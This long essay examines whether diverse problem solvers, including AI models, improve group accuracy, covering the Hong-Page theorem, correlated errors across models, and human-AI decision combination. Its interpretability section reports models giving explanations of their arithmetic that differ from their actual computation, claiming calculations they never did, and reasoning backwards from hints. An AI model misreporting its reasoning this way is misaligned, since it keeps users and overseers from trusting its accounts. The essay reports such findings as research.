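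How much copies of a model help depends on why the model gets stuck. If it gets past a particular dead end in 5% of its runs, and the runs are independent, at least one of twenty runs will succeed about 64% of the time. If the success rate is 1%, ten runs give a chance of only about 10%, and one run of a different model that succeeds 30% of the time is a much better use of money. If the model never gets past the dead end because of how it represents the problem, extra runs add nothing, which is exactly what Hong and Page assume about copies.

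The theorem's other main assumption is that for every dead end, some solver in the pool can find a way out. Six models with the same blind spot do not meet this assumption, and fifty runs divided among them would get stuck just as fifty runs of the best one would. How often this happens depends on how alike AI systems are, which has to be measured because it can't be derived from the mathematics.

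Romaniega's example of tied solvers also applies to machines. He points out that any real measurement of ability is uncertain, so several solvers may share first place. Two AI systems with the same average score may fail on the same problems, or they may fail on different ones and solve nearly everything together. Ranking them by average score doesn't show which is the case.

A person who knows what the systems are good at can pick ones that complement each other, instead of using copies of one system or a random mixture. Grim and colleagues did this when they built groups for coverage. Reijula and Kuorikoski similarly say that a manager who already knows which extra methods would help should choose those, rather than simply aim for more diversity.

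### Which problems suit an unfamiliar solver?

The random groups in these models contain unusual combinations of familiar steps, while an AI system that reasons in an unfamiliar way might have steps that no person has. On the original ring, about 154 points are dead ends for all the solvers together, because none of the next twelve points is higher. Adding more members with the usual steps, however many, would not help the group leave any of these points. A new member with three steps longer than 12 would have a 3 in 16 chance of finding a higher point from each dead end, so it would help the group leave about 29 of the 154.

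The proof about primitive sets seems to be a case like this. Another specialist who divided by the largest prime factor would probably have stopped where the others did, while GPT-5.4 Pro used a different rule.

An unfamiliar heuristic should therefore help most when no known method works reliably from one problem to the next, many methods are possible, and the group has only a few of them. It should help more if members compare their results and continue from the best one, as in a tournament. It should help less when a few methods work well on a whole family of problems and the group already has them. In the models, a small team of top performers does better under those conditions.

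The criticisms give much less support to using the best system alone. In *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, Grim and colleagues left the single best solver off their charts of group performance because it did so badly that including it would have made the rest hard to read. They mention one exception, a relay with steps of up to 24 and a smoothing factor between 20 and 30, where the best solver does better than the random group.

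A system can also win alone by being nearly perfect, which Hong and Page rule out by assumption. Thompson points out that the best algorithm for their problem checks the value of every point. For 2,000 points, a computer can do this immediately, and diverse partners have nothing to add. Twenty yes-or-no decisions have about a million combinations, which a computer can still check if each check is quick. A hundred decisions have more than 10³⁰, too many for any computer to check. On problems of that size, a system has to rely on heuristics and can get stuck.

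For most people considering adding an AI to a team, results for mixed groups are more relevant than results for wholly expert or wholly random ones. Grim and colleagues tested groups of nine with different numbers of top and random solvers. In a relay on rings with a smoothing factor above 8, groups with one or two random members did better than nine top solvers. In a tournament, every mixture beat both pure groups at every level of smoothing, and the best mixtures had three or four top solvers. In this model at least, a team of specialists gains from replacing one or two members with solvers who search differently.

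The newcomer in these simulations is quite good, though. On the original ring, only about three points separate the weakest solver from the strongest, so a team that replaces a top solver with a random one loses very little ability. The results therefore do not show that a team should add an AI system that is unusual but much worse than its other members.

Mayo-Wilson raises another practical difficulty, which is that a research group doesn't know the shape of its problem in advance. He compares the group to someone hiring explorers in the late 18th century to cross the American West, which Europeans had not yet mapped. The best team depends on how rugged the land is, which is part of what the expedition has to find out.

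If the same few systems do best on one problem after another, the problems probably have a structure that those systems can exploit. But past results are only a partial guide, because this was also true at smoothing factors of 1 and 2, where random groups still won. A better sign that a group needs a different solver may be that capable people with similar training keep getting stuck at the same point, as they did for decades with primitive sets.

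Mayo-Wilson also notes that in all these models, adding a member can never make a group worse. Real groups can get worse when they add members. Romaniega shows how much depends on this assumption by proving an opposite theorem. In his version, members can block one another and a few of the diverse group's members can make a solution worse, so the more able and less diverse group wins. He does not claim that this theorem describes society any better than the original. But an AI system that offers plausible wrong answers can make a solution worse if the group accepts them.

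Finally, the models draw solvers from every possible combination of steps, and Mayo-Wilson doubts that real people's methods vary so widely. Shared education and professional training probably lead many people to use similar methods. If so, a team of specialists has lower coverage than a random group on the ring, and a solver with different methods has more to add. But AI systems learn largely from what people have written, so they may have learned the same methods.

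## How different is AI reasoning from ours, and from that of other AI systems?

Language models learn from human text, but they do not necessarily learn human methods. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model to improve its predictions, and does not require the model to reach them the way a person would. Addition is a useful test case because most people learn the same written method at school, and researchers have traced the methods several models use instead.

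### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate replica of it from 30 million "features", many of which respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 9. They diagrammed how these features affected one another as the model answered a question, then tested the diagram by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

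For 36 + 59, they found two routes running at the same time.

| Stage | Approximate route | Exact route |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Look up a pair | About 36 plus about 60 | A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 |
| Narrow down the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer. Nothing in the diagram corresponds to carrying a 1.

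Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the sum in that conversation too and found the same two routes. In their view, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text but learned to add by a separate process, and nothing required its explanation to match its method. A model's account of its method may therefore describe how people solve the problem rather than how the model did.

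A model's account of its reasoning can also be made up. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a model that was asked for the cosine of a large number. It sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there.

The model's method of addition is only partly alien. Lindsey and colleagues note that it has memorised the sums of one-digit numbers, as many people have. Someone checking a restaurant bill might also estimate the total and then look at the last digit. The model's use of the same lookup table in other tasks seems less human. When it predicts the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature for "6 plus 9" helps it reach 1995, because the year before the journal's founding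 ends in 9. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

On other questions, the steps inside the model look ordinary. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it gets to Texas first and then to Austin, and replacing Texas with California inside the model changes the answer to Sacramento. These examples are a biased sample, because the method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Even then, it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing, and nobody knows whether the rest would look more or less familiar.

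### Strange to people, common among machines

The research company Goodfire found a more unusual method in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains that the model stores each number as a position on several circles, each of which gives the remainder after division by a different number. For example, 17 is at 1 on the circle for 2, 2 on the circle for 5, 7 on the circle for 10, and 17 on the circle for 100.

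To add 6 and 8, the model adds the two positions on each circle separately. This gives 0 on the circle for 2, 4 on the circles for 5 and 10, and 14 on the circle for 100, which together represent 14. Goodfire could change the month in the model's answer by moving the sum around the circles, although this took signals many times stronger than the natural ones. The solution is a version of Fourier decomposition, a standard mathematical technique, though the company concedes that it probably seems alien.

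Other models do something similar. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a helix, and proposes that they add by manipulating it. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds the same kind of repeating pattern in many language models, including some with quite different designs. It attributes this to constraints the models share from their training data and from the way software splits text into pieces before a model reads it. The paper compares this to eyes, which evolved separately in vertebrates and in cephalopods such as octopuses. However, some models separate the remainders much more clearly than others do.

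A method that is new to people can be common among AI systems. If an AI system's way of handling numbers helped a group of people, a second system that handled numbers the same way would add little.

An unusual method can also lead to an ordinary result, as when the AI model and a schoolchild both get 95. In Hong and Page's model, a second solver helps only if it gets stuck in different places from the first, however it searches. For AI, the corresponding evidence is which problems people and models get wrong.

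### Do people and models fail on the same problems?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The set consists of 136 original questions, each with three close variants. Four people answered each original without tools. They were right 90.8% of the time and typically took about a minute.

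The best five of 18 recent models did better than that on a single attempt, with 96% to 98% correct across all versions. But when given four attempts at each of the four versions, these models got all 16 answers right for only 85.8% of the question families on average. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the 18 models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text.

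These are odd gaps for systems that can prove theorems, but the exam cannot show how often people and models differ in general, because Kelly and colleagues selected its questions to find such differences. They kept only questions that at least three of the four people had solved and that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed.

Models also differ from people in which questions they expect to be hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared models' estimates of difficulty with students' experience. Larger models tended to agree with one another on estimates that differed systematically from what students found hard, and they were not reliably more accurate than smaller models. A teacher who relied on several models to predict where a class would struggle might get the same wrong advice from all of them.

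Other studies find that people and models make similar mistakes. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to grid puzzles from more than 1,700 people and several AI reasoning models. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, the researchers started with a short program that solves the puzzle correctly and used a language model to search for small edits that would make the program produce exactly that mistake.

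The search worked for about half of the errors, both human and machine. The edited programs suggest that people and models go wrong in the same ways, by choosing rules that are too simple, fit only some of the examples, or rely on the wrong feature. One person's answer matched the rule "pick the rightmost object", which works for the first two examples but fails on the third. The correct rule was to pick the least common object.

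This is evidence that people and models make similar kinds of errors, which is weaker than evidence that they fail on the same puzzles. A program that reproduces someone's answer may also not be the rule they had in mind, and the search found no matching program for about half of the errors.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a closer match between people and models on everyday reasoning. Changing one word in a question could make both go wrong. For example, both did well when the right answer was that some soup gets warmer, but not when the soup was on the table and the right answer was that it gets colder. The models' successes and errors were also very consistent from one model to the next.

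The difference between people and AI varies a great deal by task. It looks large for reading pictures and small for guessing a rule from a few examples or saying what happens to soup. Someone who wants an AI partner with different blind spots needs evidence from the task at hand, since findings from another task may not carry over.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Error correlation is how strongly two solvers tend to be wrong on the same problems. Measuring it takes some care, because two good solvers agree often even if they have nothing in common. If each is right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. A common measure therefore subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

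(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64 and both wrong on 4, giving 68 matching results. If they share 15 of their 20 errors, both are right on 75 and both wrong on 15, giving 90 matching results. The measure is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

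Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, object that this counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Their own measure, CAPA, counts only matching answers and uses the probability each model gives to every option. If we ignore those probabilities and assume four options per question, the two models in the example score 0.71 when they give the same wrong answer to each of the 15 questions they both miss, and 0.28 when their wrong answers differ on every one.

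Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. This is a drawback when combining models in a group, because the most accurate ones, which are the most worth adding, are also the most likely to make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong.

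| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Pairs of models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after allowing for these factors.

In a simulated job market, each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 employers had chosen at random instead, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, because the different models largely turned down the same people.

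Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because writers of multiple-choice questions include wrong options that look right, and these would attract human test-takers too. Mistakes in the answer key could also produce some of the pattern. If the key is wrong, two good models will both choose the truly correct option and be marked wrong, which would make accurate models look more alike in their errors. Neither explanation seems likely to account for the job market result, which did not involve multiple-choice questions. Both studies date from the first half of 2025, so neither covers today's leading models.

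### Time is a river

Many problems have no list of options, and a group may want an AI system mainly for its ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They used software to convert each answer into numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the answers were. For a single model, the average similarity between answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, whereas answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

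When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, the answers formed a large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". The researchers warn that combining several models may not bring real diversity if the models share much of their training.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026) think the comparison with answers to unrelated requests exaggerates the effect. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs still had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three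 times as often, so an effect remains, but it is much smaller than it first appeared.

In a direct count of the metaphors in 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, and there were many rarer comparisons. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

None of this shows that people would do better. Comparing time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, so the models may be repeating a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people in a small pilot, but suspected that AI had written most of the answers. Kim and colleagues cite some evidence from Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do.

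The results on metaphors also may not carry over to mathematics. A model that nearly always uses the river metaphor might still try several approaches to a proof, because a failed proof gives it a reason to try something else and a dull metaphor doesn't. The results are more worrying for brainstorming, where the model gets no signal that its first idea was the obvious one.

### Three ways to make AI systems differ

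In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Daniel Singer and Luca Garzino Demo, philosophers at the University of Pennsylvania, argue that groups of AI agents can avoid the risk of sameness, but only if somebody designs them to be different. They describe three sources of difference, each deeper than the last.

The cheapest way to get varied reasoning is random sampling, or running several copies of one model. The model draws each word from a set of probabilities, and raising a setting called the temperature makes unlikely words more common. Singer and Garzino Demo compare this to local search, where a lucky jump can free one copy from a spot where another is stuck.

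The evidence suggests that repeated sampling is better at fixing slips than at producing new ideas. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best models got at least one of their 16 attempts right in every family of questions, but often not all 16. But Jiang and colleagues found heavy repetition in responses to open-ended requests, even with settings that allowed plenty of randomness.

The second source is what Singer and Garzino Demo call perspective, a role that the user assigns in the prompt. For a social crisis, one copy of a model might reason as a neoclassical economist and look at incentives, while another reasons as a political theorist and looks at power. They think this can bring many of the benefits of a diverse group without a second model.

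Schaeffer and colleagues tested something similar with their metaphors. When they told models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of the variety in the combined answers more than tripled. The models also gave the obvious answer less often. Among the answers they could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the role didn't clearly give the models more ideas, since the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance.

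Assigning a model a new role may still be enough if it already has a useful method that it rarely uses, but a new role can't give it a method it lacks.

The third and deepest source of difference is constitution, meaning a model's training data or its architecture (the basic design of the network). A model trained mainly on legal texts should connect ideas differently from one trained mainly on biology. Singer and Garzino Demo also expect transformers, the usual design, to make different errors from alternatives such as Mamba or systems that combine neural networks with formal logic.

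In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that using a different architecture, Mamba, may not be enough to make models' mistakes more diverse. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing an architecture raised the rate at which two models chose the same wrong answer by only about 8 percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by about 7. Much of the agreement beyond chance must come from something else. Training data is an obvious candidate, and it is one of the two causes that *Convergent Evolution* proposes for the repeating patterns in how models represent numbers. If so, adding a model trained on unusual data may help a group more than adding one with an unusual architecture.

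### Can a model be its own critic?

It is cheaper to have one model propose an answer and then criticise it. Singer and Garzino Demo consider this useful but a weak substitute for a second reasoner, because the criticism comes from the same probabilities that produced the mistake. If the training data left out a particular chemical interaction, the model will probably miss it again when checking its answer. They object similarly to "mixture of experts" models, which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of one network. Those parts were trained together on a single objective, so they are likely to miss the same things.

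An older experiment suggests that copies can still help one another. In *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation* (2024), Lai, Potter and colleagues let ten copies of Claude 2.1 talk freely for 30 rounds. Pairs of copies then wrote sentences of at most 40 words that had to include seven unrelated words. The researchers compared the pairs with a single copy that gave the same number of answers.

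The single copy met all the requirements 82% of the time, compared with 95% for pairs that had formed on their own. These pairs did not write clearly more varied sentences than the single copy, but pairs that the researchers matched from distant parts of the conversation network did. The test used only five sets of words.

Lai and colleagues attribute the better results partly to the two copies checking each other's work. This is compatible with the argument against self-criticism. Anyone can count 40 words or notice that one of the seven is missing, so a second look by the same model catches many slips. A second look would be much less likely to catch an error that follows from something the model never learned.

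A model from another company is not automatically an independent critic. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, the largest of three Qwen models, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% for a more accurate Llama model.

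### A mixed team or the best model?

A group has reason to spread its runs over several models, instead of giving them all to the best one, if weaker models can solve problems that the best one can't. Goel and colleagues found evidence that they can. They trained larger models on the answers of small models that had already learned a task, in 12 pairings across 15 language tasks.

The larger models began with an average accuracy of 75.1%, and their small teachers had 79.2%. After the training, the larger models reached 82.5%. They gained more on tasks where their mistakes had differed more from their teachers', but this relationship was much weaker after the researchers allowed for the gap in accuracy.

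Goel and colleagues also estimated how far this could go. Training the larger models on the correct answers instead would bring their accuracy to 86.3%. Adding the questions that only the small models got right would bring the total to 89.2%, so even a clearly weaker model could add about three percentage points.

To get those three points, a group would have to know when the weaker model is right. A group that can't tell might do better running its best model again. The models in this experiment were tiny by current standards, and the result concerns training, so it doesn't show that a mix of models would beat the same number of runs of a leading model today.

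Someone choosing between two options can at least test both on problems with known answers, giving each the same number of attempts and recording which problems it fails. Goel and colleagues want developers to publish models' answers to individual questions alongside benchmark scores, which would let a group see whether a second model fails on the same questions as its first.

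## How much can a different solver add if the group may pick the wrong answer?

A second solver that fails on different questions from the first gives a group more right answers to choose from, but the group still has to choose them. Suppose an AI system flags a drug combination as dangerous and a pharmacist thinks it is harmless. The patient benefits only if the hospital follows whichever is right. The value of a different solver depends on how often exactly one of the two is right and how often the group then picks the right answer.

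### Adding up the cases

Two solvers answer the same yes-or-no question. If both are right, so is the group, and if both are wrong, choosing between their answers cannot help. Only a disagreement leaves the group anything to decide. If *q* is the share of disagreements in which the group picks the right side, then

team accuracy = P(both right) + P(exactly one right) × *q*.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use this sum together with a formula for shared mistakes. If the solvers have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂ and an error correlation of *ρ*, then

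P(both wrong) = *e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ*√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)).

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. If two solvers are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, chance accounts for 4% and shared weaknesses for another 8%, so both are wrong on 12% of questions. Each is wrong on 20%, so each is wrong alone on 8%, and exactly one of them is right on 16%.

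| Error correlation | Both right | Exactly one right | Both wrong | Team accuracy, *q* = 50% | *q* = 75% | *q* = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 32% | 4% | 80% | 88% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 16% | 12% | 80% | 84% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 76.8% | 6.4% | 16.8% | 80% | 81.6% | 83.2% |

The last column is the ceiling, the highest accuracy that any method of choosing between the two answers can reach. In the earlier example, where two models share 15 of their 20 errors on 100 questions, the ceiling is 85%.

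A group that tosses a coin to choose between its solvers' conflicting answers gains nothing from having different solvers. If it picks the right answer less than half the time, because the wrong answers are more persuasive, having different solvers makes it less accurate. When *q* is 25%, the group is right 72% of the time if its solvers' errors are independent, and 78.4% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

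Different solvers are also useful when they agree. If their errors are independent, an answer they both give to a yes-or-no question is wrong only 6% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is wrong 18% of the time, which is hardly better than asking one of them. A group with independent solvers can therefore focus its checking on the disagreements. On questions with many possible answers, two solvers can disagree when both are wrong, so a disagreement doesn't guarantee that either is right.

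### When the AI is much better than the person

Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, the person 80%, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 76% of questions, only the AI on 19%, only the person on 4%, and neither on 1%. If the pair always chose the right answer when at least one of them had it, they would be right on 99% of questions.

Someone who always sides with the AI is right in 19 out of 23 disagreements, or about 83%. The pair has to do better than that to beat the AI alone. If it picks the right side in 75% of disagreements, it scores about 93% overall, which is lower than the AI's score alone.

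The group can choose badly by rejecting a useful correction or by wrongly overruling the AI. In 1,000 questions, the person could correct the AI 40 times and could replace a right answer with a wrong one 190 times. If the group accepts half of the 40 useful corrections, it does worse than the AI alone if it wrongly overrules the AI in more than 20 of the 190 cases, or about 11%. As the AI improves, the group has less room for error. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the pair must choose correctly in about 96% of disagreements to match it, and even perfect choices would add less than one percentage point.

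Complementarity means that a human-AI team does better than either member alone. Many studies test only whether people do better with AI advice than without it. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that when the AI is more accurate than they are, people can pass this easier test by following its advice every time. The pair at 93% would pass it easily, since the person alone scores 80%.

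### Measured disagreements

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured these quantities on 3,957 questions, many of them about supervising AI systems, such as whether a model is lying or whether a planned action is unsafe. Three people answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the human one. The table compares this answer with the one from Sonnet, an Anthropic model.

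| Outcome | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% |
| Only Sonnet right | 15.5% |
| Only the people right | 12.7% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% |

Sonnet alone scored 65.3% and the people 62.5%. Always picking the right side when they disagreed would have scored 78.0%. Because Sonnet and the people were almost equally accurate, a group would have needed to pick the right side in only about 55% of disagreements to beat Sonnet.

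People also complemented the AI better than another AI did. On the questions that Shi and colleagues set aside for testing, people's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with a model's, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Google's Gemini's. The ceiling was 78% to 79% for a model paired with people and 74.9% for the two models together.

The researchers then tried rules for choosing between the answers. One rule chose the answer from the more confident source, and another chose the people's answer whenever the model's confidence fell below a set level. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing, even the best rule for each combination scored an average of 0.3 points lower than the better source alone.

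Confidence was a weak guide to whether an answer was right. A randomly chosen right answer from Sonnet had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For Gemini the figure was 68%. For the three people, measured by their level of agreement instead of stated confidence, it was 64%.

Seeing the AI's suggestions did not reliably help people choose, either. In one version of the task, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short justification. When Sonnet's top choice was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of raters who chose from the list picked the right answer in a test about lying models, and 16% in a test about emotional conversations. Picking at random from the list would have been right at least a third of the time. These were probably hard cases, since the model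 had already got them wrong, but they are also the cases where a person's judgement could add something.

When people had these suggestions, their mistakes became more like Sonnet's. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, the share that people got right fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, while overall human accuracy hardly changed. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't establish that the suggestions caused the difference. They also chose tasks on which models did poorly. They recruited raters through an online platform, so specialists working in their own field might choose better.

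### Knowing whom to believe

Confidence can help a group choose between answers a great deal when it tracks accuracy. Suppose two independent solvers each feel sure about two-thirds of the questions and get 95% of those right, but get half of the others right. Each is then right 80% of the time overall. If the group follows whoever is surer, and tosses a coin when they are equally sure, it picks the right side in 81% of disagreements and gets 90% of all questions right.

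If one of them is replaced with an AI that is also right 80% of the time but always sounds sure, the same rule gives only 85%, because the AI's confidence cancels out the person's even when the person has good reason to be sure. A group that had learned to ignore the AI's tone could get back to 90% by following the person whenever the person is sure and the AI otherwise.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, developed a statistical model that learns how informative each party's confidence is. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts it to language models and describes how it works. The model assumes that the person and the machine each have a score for every possible answer, and that the correct answer tends to score higher. From past cases with known answers, it estimates how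 much higher the correct answer tends to score, how noisy the scores are, and how strongly the person's scores correlate with the machine's. It can then combine two new judgements, weighting each by that party's record.

Guo and colleagues try to calculate the level of error correlation at which combining two solvers' answers by confidence stops helping. They write that two solvers with 80% accuracy can gain only if their error correlation is below 0.8. But their formula gives a limit of 3.2 for these solvers, which would rule out nothing, since no correlation can exceed 1. They also say that the formula is exact only for accuracies close to 50%, so it cannot show that gains are impossible for solvers this accurate.

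If the solvers' confidence does not indicate who is right, a group that chooses between two equally accurate solvers cannot expect to be more accurate than either one. If an AI is right 95% of the time and a person 80%, choosing between them by coin toss gives the average of their accuracies, 87.5%.

### Shared evidence

A group can sometimes average numerical estimates instead of choosing one. If a project will cost 100, a person's estimate of 110 and an AI's estimate of 94 average 102, which is closer than either. If the AI's estimate is 106, the average is 108, which is worse than the AI's estimate alone. In *Human-AI Ensembles*, Choudhary, Marchetti and colleagues (2023) argue that such combinations can help even when neither party is clearly more accurate and neither is accurate enough alone. For example, a hiring manager draws on experience that is hard to write down, while a machine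 can fit complicated patterns in its data. Their argument is theoretical and does not cover generative AI.

To learn how to weigh an AI's forecasts, people need cases where the truth later became known. These are scarce for new scientific questions, where an unfamiliar solver might be most useful. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a forecaster who knows how good their own forecasts are and can compare them with an AI's, but does not know how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. If they knew this too, any useful information the AI added would be enough for a gain.

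Without that knowledge, the forecaster can still be certain of a gain on average if the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum relationship to the truth and its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as the forecaster's. To get this gain, the forecaster should move their own forecast slightly in the direction of the part of the AI's forecast that theirs would not have predicted.

If the errors do tend to go in the same direction, the guarantee holds only when the overlap is small. Byun and Wilder measure the overlap by covariance, which is how far two quantities vary together. If noise makes up half of the variation in the forecaster's own predictions, the covariance between the two sets of errors must be less than half of the minimum covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. If noise makes up a tenth, the limit is a tenth of that minimum. The limit is therefore stricter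 for a good forecaster than for a poor one.

Byun and Wilder found that people's errors correlated positively with language models' errors in real forecasting and social science data. Telling a model to focus on factors others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

People can also lose accuracy by listening to an AI that repeats what they already know. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have a disease or not, and a test result raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. An AI that has seen only the same test result also reports 80%. A doctor who treats this report as independent evidence multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 16 to 1, or 94%, although the AI has added no new information.

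Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. They show that the benefit of AI advice equals the value of its new information minus the cost of using it badly. An ideal reasoner never pays that cost and so never loses from advice. For people who neglect correlation, the result depends on how much of the AI's information they already have:

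- With little overlap, they gain even from a weak AI.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes them worse and only a stronger one helps.
- With heavy overlap, assisted people are never the best choice. As the AI improves, the best arrangement changes directly from people alone to the AI alone.

In this model, if the AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better, the AI alone always ends up outperforming people working with it. This happens later if the AI draws on different evidence than people do, which is a reason to want an unfamiliar partner even when people are poor at weighing its advice.

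### The oracle assumption

The limit described so far applies when the group chooses between finished answers. Solvers can exceed it by building on each other's partial work. On the six-point ring, A and B stop at 40 and 30 when each starts from point 1 alone, so choosing between their answers gives at most 40, but working in relay they reach 90. To work this way, the group has to judge at every step whether the new solution is better than the old one.

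Under Hong and Page's oracle assumption, the group in their theorem always judges correctly. Romaniega points out that the group therefore always ends in complete agreement.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who uses the theorem to argue for democracy, describes its conditions as "not utterly demanding". But in the passage that Romaniega quotes, she also says that the best solution must be "obvious to all of them" once somebody makes them think of it. That is plausible for a wrongly addressed letter, but very demanding for a pension reform, whose effects may take decades to appear.

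Jonathan Benson argues in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* that Landemore underestimates how complex political problems are by relying on an oracle. His model of deliberation instead uses diminishing returns, so each additional person who thinks the same way adds less. He concludes that diversity still supports democratic deliberation on complex problems, but cannot by itself show that democracy is better than every alternative.

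The assumption can fail because people misjudge a solution or because they want different things. Romaniega notes that political philosophers do not usually assume a single scale of value. If one planner cares mainly about journey times and another about noise, each may reject the other's improvements to a transport plan, and the search stops early even though neither has made a mistake. Better checking cannot settle such a dispute. In mathematics and much of science, people mostly agree about what counts as a right answer, so misjudgement is the greater danger.

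A single misjudgement can make a search stop at a much worse point. The points on the small ring are worth 10, 40, 20, 60, 30 and 90, and A looks one point ahead while B looks two. Suppose both misread the value of point 5 as 95 instead of 30. The table gives the true value of the point where each search stops.

| Starting point | A alone | B alone | A and B in relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 90 |
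| 2 | 40 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 90 | 30 |
| 5 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 6 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Average | 43.3 | 60 | 60 |
| Average without the mistake | 63.3 | 60 | 90 |

The relay's average falls by 30 and A's by 20. B's stays the same, because B already got stuck at point 5 whenever it landed there. The relay now does no better than B alone, so one misread value has cancelled the whole benefit of the second solver. Starting from point 4, the relay does worse than B alone. B would jump over point 5 and reach 90, but in the relay A goes first and moves to point 5, and neither solver will leave because 90 looks worse than 95.

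The damage also depends on who makes the mistake. If only B misreads point 5, A sees that it is worth 30 and moves on to point 6, and the relay still averages 90. If only A misreads it, B knows that point 5 is poor but has no step to a better one, and the average falls to 60. A group therefore benefits from members who misjudge different things, provided that whoever notices a mistake can also correct it.

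### A thousand strange proposals

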